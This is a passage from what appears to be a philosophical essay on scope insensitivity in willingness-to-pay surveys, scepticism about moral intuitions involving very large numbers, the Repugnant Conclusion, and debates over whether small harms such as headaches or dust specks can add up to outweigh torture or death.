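Burrows and colleagues proposed elasticities of 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds. Whitehead rejects fixed cut-offs as arbitrary, as do Dugstad and colleagues, while Lopes and Kipperberg consider 0.2 adequate for their survey on oil spills. They report an elasticity of 0.27 between the smallest and largest spills, using a formula that divides each change by the average of the two values. The logarithmic formula gives 0.12 for the same answers, so whether the survey meets the 0.2 threshold depends on the choice of formula.

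Better presentation seems to make people more sensitive to magnitude. Chung showed people a nine-minute film about the Amazon, either on a tablet or in virtual reality, and then asked what they would pay to protect 20% and 50% of the forest. The elasticities were 0.58 and 0.59, so people offered roughly two-thirds more for two and a half times as much forest. But everyone valued both programmes, so some may have raised their second answer to be consistent. Carson answers that concern with a survey about Mono Lake in California, where people valued two rises in the water level highly but a third hardly at all. The third would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers, so people were evidently considering more than the quantity of water.

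### Reasons for paying little more

Lopes and Kipperberg collect thirteen explanations for scope insensitivity. Several of them would make a flat response perfectly rational.

The most common explanation is diminishing marginal value. In one survey about giant pandas, people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares of habitat and almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. That makes sense if a modest reserve is enough for the pandas. The explanation fits the oil ponds less well, because each bird dies separately and even the largest programme saves only 2% of the population.

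Substitutes can have a similar effect. A Toronto family that wants somewhere to fish may gain a lot from one healthy lake and little from the next hundred. This gives the family a good reason to pay little more for all of them than for one, but that reason reflects the lakes' value for its holidays and doesn't account for the benefit to the fish.

Limited budgets may also hold payments down. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that typical answers are far too small for wealth to constrain them. Alan Randall and John Hoehn pointed out in 1996 that much of a household's income is already committed in the short run, so people may have little available for good causes. Lopes and Kipperberg found that sensitivity did not improve when they accounted for income. A household could still reasonably set a fixed charity budget, and someone might then offer $80 for any number of birds because that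 is the size of the budget.

People may also doubt that the larger programme would achieve its aims. Respondents in Kentucky valued saving all of the state's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they found the complete plan implausible. The Norwegians had read that a spill was certain without new precautions, but on average they put the chance of a small spill at 54% and of a very large one at 27%. Expected-value calculation requires discounting for such doubts. When Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for these beliefs, their elasticity rose from 0.27 to 0.41. But halving the probability offsets only a twofold difference in size, and the largest spill was 80 times the size of the smallest.

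Kahneman and Knetsch favoured the warm-glow account, which holds that survey respondents are buying moral satisfaction, at about the same price whatever the cause. Many economists reply that people's motives are not their concern. One of them, Glenn Harrison, wrote that he calls his own utility "jolly" and that others may call theirs what they like. Harrison has a point, since paying for a good feeling is not irrational. It is a mistake only when the buyer's aim was to help as many birds as possible. But if people are buying the feeling, the price is no guide to the value of the birds.

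Kahneman had earlier suggested that people express an attitude instead of a price. Someone who writes $80 may mean "I strongly disapprove of birds dying in oil", and the disapproval needn't grow with the number of birds. That is reasonable to express, but it's a bad answer to the survey question. Treating it as a price will mislead both the agency and a respondent who later uses it to decide where to give. People may also have moral reasons, separate from these economic ones, for not scaling their concern.

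These explanations justify much of the gap between the observed elasticities and 1, but they don't obviously justify an elasticity of 0.02 or the higher offers that some households made for a smaller cut in their risk of cancer.

### The adding-up dispute

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, proposed a stricter test, called the adding-up test. If someone would pay $30 to clean a river and, having paid for that, another $10 to clean a nearby lake, they should be willing to pay $40 for both. The $10 already reflects diminishing value and substitutes, so neither can explain a failure.

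They applied the idea to an earlier survey by David Chapman and colleagues and judged its response to scope inadequate. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misread the scenarios and that the test couldn't be applied to them. Whitehead argued in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation* (2016) that adding-up was a flawed measure of whether a response is large enough, and proposed scope elasticity instead.

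In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) ran a version of Chapman's survey with new respondents. They split the programme into four parts, and the payments for the parts added up to about three times the payment for the whole. Whitehead objected that the data were poor and that the questions didn't match the theory. For example, people who imagine the earlier improvements as already in place still have the money they would have spent on them, so they can offer more for the next one.

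The critics answered in 2020 with a list of twelve mistakes. They also found that in 12 of the 15 Whitehead datasets they examined, the share of people willing to pay sometimes went up when the price did. *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), a post on an economics blog, says this reply apparently ended the debate.

Whitehead had responded the year before the post appeared. In *They doth protest too much, methinks* (Whitehead, 2024), he admits one of the twelve mistakes, a basic statistical error, and recalculates. The four parts now add up to $1,114, which falls inside the 95% confidence interval for the whole ($234 to $2,062), so he concludes that the data don't show a failure.

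That is correct, but it is a weak defence of the respondents. The best estimate for the whole is $434, and the parts add up to more than two and a half times that. An interval that wide is as compatible with a large inconsistency as with none. The dispute has mostly shown that this survey was too imprecise to settle the matter.

### What a payment says about moral value

Willingness to pay is how much else a person would give up for a programme, given their income and what they believe about it. In Herrin, richer households offered more for cleaner water, and people over 55 offered substantially less, presumably because the cancers would take 20 to 30 years to appear. Both patterns make sense if the question is whether the town would rather have filters or money, but neither is evidence of how much a death from cancer matters.

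The same is true of the birds. A shopper could believe that saving 200,000 birds is exactly a hundred times as good as saving 2,000 and still offer about the same for either, because a household budget limits what the shopper can pay, while moral value has no such limit. Each shopper also saw only one of the three numbers, so nobody said that the extra 198,000 birds were worth $8. To find out whether anyone believes that, a researcher would have to ask people to compare the programmes directly.

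The surveys therefore give little support to the claim that people have mistaken moral beliefs about large numbers, and much better support to a practical warning against judging the size of a problem by how much one feels like paying to solve it. That warning also applies to people who want to multiply the value of one bird by the number of birds. Dividing the shoppers' answers by the number of birds gives 4 cents a bird in one group and less than a twentieth of a cent in another, while Soares's student Daniel started from $3 for a single bird. The surveys provide no reason to prefer any of these three figures.

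## Should intuitions about very large numbers be discounted?

Many people think that no number of trivial pains could be worse than one person's torture, and that no number of barely worthwhile lives could be better than a large population of wonderful ones. Anyone who simply adds up harms and benefits has to disagree with both claims, provided the number is large enough. Some philosophers reply that these intuitions count for nothing because nobody can grasp the numbers involved. This view is called large number scepticism, and it relies on a simple argument:

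1. If a process does not respond to a morally relevant quantity, its results are no evidence about cases that turn on that quantity.
2. Moral intuition does not respond to differences between very large numbers.
3. So moral intuition is no evidence about cases that turn on very large numbers.

This is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief loses its support because the process that produced it is not sensitive to whether the belief is true.

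Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, points out that sceptics don't object to every judgement about large numbers. Seven billion mild hangnail pains are worse than 100,000, other things being equal, and we can know this from the principle that more pain is worse, without picturing either number. We can know in the same way that saving more lives is better than saving fewer. Scepticism matters only when a difference in number competes with a difference in how much is at stake for each person. Many public health choices weigh similar lives against each other, so this scepticism doesn't affect them.

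### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known case of this kind is the Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984. It is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population whose members had lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. Parfit wanted to avoid this conclusion. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues that we should accept it, and adapts one of Parfit's arguments into a short proof. In the table, a welfare level of 0 marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

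| World | Who lives there | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

Population A+ contains everyone in population A, all better off, plus additional people whose lives are worth living. Population Z contains the same people as A+, but with more total welfare, shared equally. If both changes are improvements, then A+ is better than A and Z is better than A+, so Z is better than A. Similar steps imply that for any happy population, a large enough population of people who are barely content would be better.

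Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of these principles, each of which seems obviously right on its own. But philosophers sometimes reject an argument because its conclusion is incredible, without knowing which step went wrong. Huemer accepts that this can be reasonable, but thinks it is less so when the intuition against the conclusion has no other support and there is a plausible account of the bias behind it. He therefore needs to provide such an account.

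### Why imagination might mislead

Broome (2004), in *Weighing lives*, writes that tens of billions of people are "beyond intuition", even for the best philosophers. He compares moral judgement to building bridges. People who laid logs across streams could judge a log by eye because they had long experience of wood. When engineers began to span wide rivers with steel, they could no longer judge by eye and had to calculate. The cables of a suspension bridge, for example, look much too thin. Similarly, our moral intuitions come from dealing with the few people around us, and Broome thinks that problems involving millions require a theory.

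Engineers trust their theory partly because the bridges stay up. Broome acknowledges that ethics has no comparable test, since a mistaken moral theory never visibly fails. He concludes that we depend on theory even more than engineers do and must be exceptionally careful with it. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that if we have no experience of cases on this scale and no way to test a theory about them, we should be less confident in the theory as well as in the intuition.

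Huemer describes in more detail how the error might arise. People are in almost the same state of mind when they imagine a billion years as when they imagine a million. Their feelings about an imagined world depend heavily on how well its inhabitants live but, above a fairly low number, very little on how many there are. World Z's great advantage is the size of its population, so people would undervalue Z even if size mattered enormously.

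Huemer adds three other sources of distortion. People may ask themselves which world they would rather live in, which favours A and ignores the numbers. They may also have trouble telling a life slightly worth living from one slightly worse than nothing, and so picture Z as a world of misery. Finally, people underestimate how small quantities add up. In a 1978 study, people were more willing to wear seatbelts after hearing the risk of injury over a lifetime of driving than after hearing the risk per trip. His own example is a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, which would be about 18 million miles thick if folded in half fifty times.

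Alastair Norcross applied similar reasoning to the claim that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. If that is true, one death is presumably also worse than any amount of inconvenience. Lower speed limits would save lives at the expense of convenience, yet few people want a drastically lower limit. This is a problem for anyone who gives life absolute priority. But drivers who accept higher speed limits are mostly taking a tiny risk themselves for their own convenience, which is easier to justify than letting one identified person die to spare strangers a headache.

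The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene has also argued for scepticism, on more empirical grounds. Some of his background evidence is about how badly people understand their own choices. In one experiment he describes, shoppers chose between identical pairs of tights. They preferred those on the right, but explained their choice by the knit or the elasticity. Philosophers might similarly be inventing their reasons, whether for finding Z repugnant or for adding up welfare, so the experiment doesn't favour either side.

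### How much the psychology supports

The second premise of the debunking argument is a psychological claim. In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) considers four kinds of evidence for it: scope insensitivity in willingness-to-pay surveys, people's diminishing sensitivity to additional deaths, the limits of the brain's basic number systems, and people's tendency to be moved more by single victims than by groups. Mogensen concludes that none of these makes a convincing case for scepticism. There are good reasons to agree, though they are stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others.

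The surveys are weak evidence for discounting intuitions about very large numbers. Each shopper in the bird survey was given one number of birds and asked how much they would pay, whereas a philosopher comparing populations A and Z sees both and isn't asked to pay anything.

The finding about single victims doesn't apply to the Repugnant Conclusion either. Kogut and Ritov's students didn't favor the single child when they compared the options directly. The Repugnant Conclusion is also a direct comparison, and neither of its worlds presents a single identified person.

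Diminishing sensitivity is more relevant, but if concern keeps rising, however slowly, it does not by itself explain the intuition that no number of hangnails could be worse than torture. Suppose that people's concern rises with the square root of the number of hangnails, and that torture is as bad as a million hangnails. They would then need a trillion hangnails, rather than a million, before the hangnails seemed worse. That is a huge error, but it only moves the tipping point. For people to think that no number would ever be enough, their concern has to stop rising altogether, or the tipping point has to be so far away that nobody considers it. Huemer's claim that all large quantities feel much the same would explain the intuition.

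The brain's number sense, which estimates quantities without counting, becomes less precise as quantities grow. It mainly distinguishes ratios, so telling 100 dots from 200 is about as easy as telling 10 from 20. This is a limit on perception, but people can use numerals and words to think about quantities they could never perceive. Anyone who has learned the words knows that a billion is a thousand million. Someone who discounts moral intuitions about large numbers because of this limit has to show that those intuitions depend on number sense and not at all on numerals and words, which is much harder than showing that number sense has limits.

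### Torture and 128 years of hangnails

Pummer replies to the sceptics without disputing the psychology. His example is the claim, which he calls Hangnails for Torture, that for any excruciating torture lasting at least two years, some large number of mild, minute-long hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, would be worse. This seems false to many people. Pummer grants that they cannot imagine the numbers involved, which might amount to billions of years of hangnail pain, and asks what they would think if they could.

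If people would still find the claim false under good conditions, they have a reason to reject it. The sceptic objects only that people form the intuition under bad conditions, so one formed under good conditions should count. Knowing what that intuition would be is then evidence too, just as we can rely on what an accurate instrument would show without having the instrument.

To find out what people would think, Pummer starts with numbers they can imagine. A year contains about 525,000 minutes, and most of us have some idea of what a year of continual hangnail pain would be like. We can also picture 16 people who each have a year of it. So he asks whether two years of torture is worse than 4 years of hangnails, then 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. The torture is the worst we can imagine, so we can still picture both sides of the comparison. Spreading the hangnails over more people, so that each person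 has only one, would presumably make them seem no worse.

At every step, Pummer and many others think the torture is worse, and they are as confident at 128 as at 4. He argues that if some number of hangnails would eventually seem worse than the torture, people's confidence should fall as X approaches that number. It doesn't fall, so he infers that no such number exists and that people with unlimited imaginations would still reject Hangnails for Torture.

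Some people say that they do become slightly less confident as the number of hangnails grows. Pummer suggests that they may be noticing that the hangnails are getting worse in total, which is true but doesn't mean that the total is getting any closer to being as bad as the torture. He compares this with a choice between preventing a child's torture and murder and giving each of L people a lick of a lollipop. Few of us become less sure about saving the child as L grows. Pummer's argument is only meant for people who share these reactions, and he doesn't say that anyone else's moral judgement is defective. He also leaves open how strong a reason the argument provides compared with the arguments on the other side.

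### Do small cases predict large ones?

Most people are certain that a cargo ship weighs more than 4 feathers, and equally certain that it weighs more than 8, 16 or 128. A large enough pile of feathers would outweigh the ship, but 128 feathers are still so much lighter than the ship that people have no reason to be less certain.

The hangnail case could work the same way. Pummer mentions that 10,000 hangnail pains, about a week's worth, might seem worse than one second of torture. At that rate, two years of torture would be as bad as 1.2 million years of hangnail pain. Pummer's largest value of X, 128 years, is about 1/9,400 of that. Someone who accepted this rate would give the same six answers as Pummer, with the same confidence. Both sides predict those answers, so they are hardly evidence for either.

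Pummer thinks that some people can go further, because football fans have a sense of how many people fill a stadium. If 50,000 fans each had a year of hangnails, X would be about 4% of the way to 1.2 million, which makes the test somewhat better. The series would also be more informative if confidence depended on how many times X had doubled, since going from 4 to 128 takes five doublings and going from 4 to 1.2 million takes about eighteen. But Pummer gives no reason to think it does.

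Mathematicians have a related worry about generalizing from small numbers. Paseau (2021) notes in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* that the individual cases supporting a claim about all whole numbers are usually small, and that mathematicians distrust such evidence unless they have some other reason to believe the claim. Their distrust has proved justified. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any number above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The conjecture first fails at 906,150,257.

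People who add up lives also extrapolate, from cases such as the two children on the railway line to cases involving billions of people. They have a reason to do so, since it's hard to see why a stranger's life should be worth less because a billion other people exist. Pummer's conclusion needs its own supporting reason. The obvious candidates are theories that limit how harms add up, on which trivial harms cannot outweigh a grave one however many people suffer them. But if one of those theories is right, the series from 4 to 128 is unnecessary.

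This suggests a better reply to the sceptic than the one Pummer gives. We don't need to picture a billion even numbers to know that they never add up to an odd number. Similarly, someone may conclude from what hangnails and torture are like that no number of hangnails is as bad as torture, without trying to imagine any particular number. The limits of imagination wouldn't discredit that thought, though it would still need a defence, like any other moral principle.

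### Keeping the ratio fixed

Pummer also considers an extrapolation in the other direction. If 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture, then perhaps 20,000 are worse than two seconds and 30,000 worse than three. If our confidence never fell as we continued, we could conclude that enough hangnails would be worse than two years of torture.

He rejects this argument because our confidence does fall. Many people who accept the claim for one second are unsure about it for several minutes and find it implausible for hours or days. These durations are all easy to imagine, as are the numbers of hangnails at which doubts begin. He concludes that people are responding to something besides the ratio.

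Huemer uses a similar pair of cases to reach the opposite conclusion. Some philosophers think fifty years of ecstasy is better than any amount of mild pleasure. Yet one second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure. Huemer trusts the judgement about one second because we can grasp both durations. He thinks the judgement about fifty years is mistaken because the period of mild pleasure needed to outweigh the ecstasy is too long to imagine.

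Pummer is probably right that the ratio shouldn't stay fixed, but the most natural explanation doesn't support his argument. Two years of torture is worse than sixty-three million separate seconds of it because the victim has no chance to recover, lives in terror of what comes next and may be permanently broken. Someone who adds up harms can accept this and conclude that each second of a long torture is as bad as a million hangnails rather than 10,000. The number of hangnails needed to outweigh the torture would then be a hundred times larger but still finite.

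### The same problem with a thousand people

If large numbers explain why the Repugnant Conclusion seems false, it should seem much more acceptable with small ones. We can check this by dividing Huemer's populations by 100,000. World A then has ten people at welfare level 100, world A+ has the same ten at 101 and 990 more at 1, and world Z has a thousand people at 3. The proof still works, and Pummer suggests that most people have a fairly good grasp of numbers below a thousand. But it still seems doubtful that a thousand barely worthwhile lives are better than ten wonderful ones.

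Jacobsson (2019) raises this problem for Broome's approach in a bachelor's thesis, *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*. Jacobsson also discusses a version of scepticism that avoids the problem, proposed by Johan Gustafsson, who later published *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion* (Gustafsson, 2022). As Jacobsson describes it, intuition becomes unreliable when trade-offs are extreme, whether or not the numbers are large. Comparing a thousand lives at 3 with ten at 100 is still a fairly extreme trade-off, so Gustafsson can distrust our reaction to the small version as well.

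Jacobsson objects that Gustafsson has to explain why people's judgements are so systematic. People's intuitions mostly favour A, but if extreme trade-offs merely made judgement erratic, we would expect some people to be strongly drawn to Z and others to A. A consistent bias could explain this pattern, and Huemer's other distortions could produce one, since people can misjudge a life at level 3 however many people live it. But those explanations don't depend on scope insensitivity.

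Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who gives priority to reducing extreme suffering, points out that people also fail to grasp how intense suffering can be. Most people have had a hangnail but have never been tortured. Pummer makes the comparison manageable by choosing the worst torture we can imagine, but real torture may be far worse than what his readers imagine. If so, people underestimate both the number of hangnails and how bad the torture is, and correcting the two errors would push their judgement in opposite directions. Nobody has measured either error in these cases, so a sceptic who corrects only for the numbers has no reason to think the result is closer to the truth.

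### What the debunking argument assumes

The philosopher Guy Kahane divides debunking arguments into a causal premise about where a belief comes from and an epistemic premise that this source does not track the truth. Psychology can support the causal premise, but the epistemic premise faces Berker's problem because it needs a prior view about what is important. If no number of hangnails could be as bad as torture, the number is irrelevant to the comparison, and people whose intuitions don't respond to it haven't overlooked anything. Sceptics who start by assuming that the number is decisive have therefore assumed most of what they wanted to prove.

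Huemer has a good answer to this. He says we should expect people's intuitions to more or less ignore the size of world Z whether or not size is morally relevant. We can therefore recognize that these intuitions are unreliable without assuming that numbers matter, just as a driver can recognize that a fuel gauge is stuck on full without knowing how much fuel is in the tank. But without that assumption, the argument shows only that the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is unreliable. This is no evidence that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, so the positive case for it has to come from Huemer's proof.

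The proof relies on intuitions too. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, makes the same observation about Peter Singer, who argues that we wrongly feel less obliged to help people who are far away. Singer's criticism depends on the intuition that distance is morally irrelevant. Sharon Street goes further, arguing that if our original moral judgements were badly contaminated, reflection would only be sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Huemer's response is to give less weight to the kinds of intuition most open to bias. This is sensible and somewhat favours his principles, because we can judge that if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A, without imagining a large number of people.

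However, abstract principles can mislead in other ways. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, discusses an example from another of Parfit's arguments. Parfit thought it plausible that, for any population of people with good lives, some much larger population whose members were slightly worse off would be better. Repeating this step seems to lead eventually to lives barely worth living, but Broome shows that it need not. Suppose that welfare falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, with each drop half the size of the last. Every population in the series can be better than the one before, yet welfare always stays above 50.

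Parfit needed the stronger of two similar principles to reach the Repugnant Conclusion. Under the weaker principle, every population has some drop in welfare that more people could make up for, but the drop can keep shrinking from one population to the next. Under the stronger principle, there is a drop of one fixed size that more people could make up for in every population. Broome thinks intuition can't be expected to respond reliably to such a subtle difference, so people who find the stronger principle attractive may only have support for the weaker one.

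Broome now writes that it is not implausible to deny the Repugnant Conclusion. This is consistent with his 2004 warning, since one can distrust an intuition against a claim without accepting the claim. His objection to Parfit's argument doesn't affect Huemer's proof, which gets from A to Z in two steps rather than through a long series. Anyone who prefers world A therefore still has to say which of Huemer's principles is false. The difficulty of imagining billions of people doesn't settle that question, because the same principles conflict with the same intuition when there are only a thousand people.

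## Can it be right to refuse to add up small harms?

Some people refuse on principle to add up small harms, and their reasons don't depend on how well anyone can picture a large number. In 2007 Yudkowsky posed the best-known test of this refusal by asking whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in one eye. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s. Yudkowsky would choose the torture, but most of the readers who answered him chose the specks.

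A reply on the same website, *How bad is the torture option?*, tries to add up the harms. Its author supposes that a moment of torture is about 524,000 times as bad as a moment with a speck, and that people have ten such moments a second. Fifty years then contain about 16 billion moments (the post gives 1.5 billion, which is the number of seconds), and the torture is as bad as some 8 million billion specks. 3^^^3 is so much larger that the answer would be the same even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of a trillion. But people who choose the specks deny that any number of specks, spread over different people, is as bad as fifty years of torture, and the author has to assume the opposite before multiplying.

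Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, imagines a public health manager who can either save one young adult from fatal appendicitis or spare some number of people a mild headache for a day. He thinks the manager should save the young adult, however many headaches there are, but should let the young adult die if the manager could instead prevent enough cases of paraplegia. Many philosophers share both judgements, and surveys suggest that much of the public does too. This combination is called limited aggregation, the view that we may add up harms only when each is serious enough compared with the gravest competing harm.

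### Justifying an act to each person

Much of the philosophical support for refusing to add up small harms comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His theory, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, is that an act is permissible only if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People object only on their own behalf, so their objections are not added together. If preventing a million headaches meant letting one person die, that person would have a stronger objection than anyone with a headache.

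In Scanlon's example, Jones has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match has up to an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait, so they are weighing his pain against a short disappointment for each of many viewers. Scanlon thinks they should free him now, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quoted the case during that year's tournament and joked that it might persuade some Harvard philosophers but not the general public.

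Comparing people one at a time creates a difficulty when the harms are equal. If a rescuer has a drug that could save either one stranger or five others, each of the six has the same complaint about dying, and every comparison is a tie. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, accepted this result and would toss a coin to decide between the one and the five. He argued that "suffering is not additive in this way", since many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

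*Never Just Save the Few* (Sung 2022) sets out one of Taurek's main arguments. Suppose a rescuer can use a drug to save either David, whom the rescuer knows and likes, or five other people. Most people think the rescuer may give David the drug. But if the five had a contract for it, friendship would be no excuse for breaking the contract. Taurek infers that without a contract, the rescuer has no genuine obligation to save the five.

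Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, notes that what we owe to strangers may depend on what we would lose by helping them. We ought to save a stranger's umbrella if we lose nothing by doing so, but not if we would lose our lives. Losing a friend is a heavy loss, so we can be permitted to save our friend David and still have a duty to save five strangers rather than a sixth. Sung adds that even someone almost convinced by the argument about David shouldn't simply pick the one. If numbers don't matter, saving the five is no worse, and if they do, it is better. This reasoning is weaker for anyone who suspects that fairness requires a coin toss, because saving the five without one might then be wrong.

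Scanlon rejected the coin toss too. If a rescuer would toss a coin to choose between two strangers, and would still toss it after a third joined one side, the third could object that their life had made no difference to the decision. Tomlin (2017) reports in *On Limited Aggregation* that Scanlon requires a rescuer to give each person's claim "the same moral force". So contractualists have a way to count equal harms.

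They have more difficulty explaining the judgement about paraplegia. The young adult who would die has a stronger complaint than anyone facing paraplegia, so comparing complaints one at a time favours the young adult, however many people face paraplegia. Scanlon answers that numbers also count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Tomlin remarks that fitting this answer into the rest of Scanlon's theory is a challenge.

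### Voorhoeve's rule

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea of relevance into a rule with five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if, and only if, it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
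5. The right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

The fourth clause requires a way to decide when a claim is strong enough to be relevant. Voorhoeve's test is to imagine that the person facing the lesser harm must choose between preventing it and saving a stranger's life, when nobody else can help. Their claim is relevant if morality would permit them to put themselves first. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own resources to keep the use of their legs, though saving the stranger would be admirable. A claim to be spared a headache is not relevant, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

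Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, pose the choice between saving one person from death and saving a thousand from paraplegia. Partial aggregation adds up weaker claims only if each is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim against death has a strength of 10, one against paraplegia 6 and one against a mild migraine 0.001. The thousand paraplegia claims are strong enough to count, and their total of 6,000 outweighs the one death. If every claim counted, more than 10,000 migraines would outweigh the death too. Under partial aggregation, migraines do not count against a death, however many there are. They count in full when only migraines are at stake, so a clinic that can treat either ten migraines or a thousand should treat the thousand.

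John Halstead objects that such modifications are ad hoc, made to reach the answers people already wanted. Voorhoeve replies that a moral principle gains support from explaining confident judgements, provided it also coheres with deeper ideals. That is a fair reply, but the test relies on a permission to put oneself first, which belongs to the person whose legs are at stake. The health manager isn't that person, and it isn't obvious why someone else's permission should determine which harms the manager counts. Kneer and Viehoff also found that people's views on how far they may favour themselves don't significantly match their views on which harms are relevant. Victor Tadros more simply treats it as a basic moral fact that much stronger claims cancel weak ones. His view doesn't depend on that permission, but it gives the manager no method for deciding when a claim is weak enough to be cancelled.

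### Fifty thousand deaths and five thousand

Wherever the line falls, it separates harms of different sizes, so when everyone faces the same harm, all the claims are relevant and, under the fifth clause, add up without limit. Saving 50,000 people from death is then ten times as important as saving 5,000, as it is for a utilitarian. A donor who feels the same about both rescues can't use limited aggregation to justify that response.

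The view also requires us to consider how many people are harmed when the harms are comparable but not equal, such as death and paraplegia. It departs from ordinary addition only when one person stands to lose far more than any of the others. Refusing to torture one person to spare many others a dust speck in the eye is therefore different from scope insensitivity, and a person can have a principled reason for the refusal without having one for the insensitivity.

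### The chain of small steps

The main argument against refusing to add up small harms moves from torture to specks in steps that almost everyone accepts. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, uses the example of hot water. Boiling one person in water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit is torture. Putting 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees is surely worse, and putting 10,000 people in water at 199.98 degrees is worse again. After 9,000 such steps, the water is at 110 degrees, an uncomfortably hot bath, and 10^18,000 people are in it. That is far more than the number of atoms in the universe, though still vastly fewer than 3^^^3. If every step makes things worse, then that many people in uncomfortably hot baths is worse than one person being boiled.

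The argument has two premises. The first, replacement, is that things get worse when a harm becomes very slightly milder but affects vastly more people. The second, transitivity, is that if one outcome is worse than another, and that one is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third. Norcross (1997) builds a coarser chain in *Comparing Harms*, from one death through mutilations, broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches.

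Anyone who rejects replacement has to say that some harm is worse than any number of slightly milder ones. Death is the obvious candidate, but Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Bentham's Bulldog gives another argument, which varies how long a pain lasts. If a pain lasts ten minutes, it seems worse for 100,000 times as many people to have it for one second less. Repeating this step 599 times leads to an enormous number of one-second pains. It also seems worse if each of these pains becomes very slightly milder but lasts ten minutes. Together, these steps lead from the original pain to many slightly milder pains of the same length, so anyone who rejects the direct move from one to the other must also reject one of these steps.

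A commenter on the essay replies that pain is not one continuous scale. The commenter compares it to radiation, where a single gamma ray can dislodge an electron that a trillion radio waves can't, and says that dust specks and torture excite different nerve fibres. But the fibres that the commenter associates with torture also carry the pain of a pinprick. If the scale broke between the two kinds of fibre, one pinprick would be worse than any number of specks, and enough pinpricks could still outweigh torture.

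The other way out is to give up transitivity, which Larry Temkin has been willing to consider. The harms then form a cycle. In Norcross's example, a million broken legs are worse than one death, ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs, and one death is worse than ten billion mild headaches. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who must cause one of the three. Each option is worse than one of the others, so a driver who must choose the best one has no permissible choice. Bentham's Bulldog adds that someone with cyclic preferences would pay a penny for each swap around the cycle and lose three cents to end up where they started.

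These objections are serious for Temkin because his view is about which outcomes are worse. Scanlon and Voorhoeve, however, make claims about whom to help, and Tomlin shows that even a utilitarian should expect cycles in those choices. Suppose one of three candidates will get a prize. Giving it to A would please the public more than giving it to B, and B more than C, but C's misery at losing to A in particular would outweigh the public's preference for A. A utilitarian would choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

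| Position | Accepts every step? | Accepts transitivity? |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation (Norcross, Yudkowsky) | Yes, and so accepts that enough specks are worse than torture | Yes |
| Some harm is worse than any number of slightly milder ones | No | Yes |
| Limited aggregation about outcomes (Temkin) | Yes | No |
| Limited aggregation about whom to help (Voorhoeve) | Yes, as pairwise choices | Not for choices between simply described options |

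So one can consistently agree with Norcross that enough headaches are a worse outcome than a death, and still believe that nobody should let a person die to prevent them. This seems to be the most defensible form of the refusal. But it implies that somewhere along the chain, a harm that can outweigh a death if enough people suffer it is next to an almost identical harm that never can. Pummer has pointed out the same awkward feature in theories that reject transitivity.

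Refusing to add up small harms can also make the choice between two groups depend on whether someone else needs rescuing. In one of Tomlin's cases, a rescuer should save 100 people from mild impairment rather than ten from severe impairment. If the rescuer could instead save one dying person, the claims of the 100 are no longer relevant, and the rescuer should save the ten. Defenders reply that it would be disrespectful to let someone die to prevent mild impairments, but not to prevent severe ones. Tomlin finds this convincing, and it seems reasonable that the presence of a dying person should affect what a rescuer may do.

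### When adding people reverses the verdict

Tomlin's own objection is harder to answer. Suppose that ten severe impairments narrowly outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, and that mild impairments are too minor to be weighed against a death. A rescuer choosing between one dying person and ten people facing severe impairment should save the ten. Now add one person facing mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other side.

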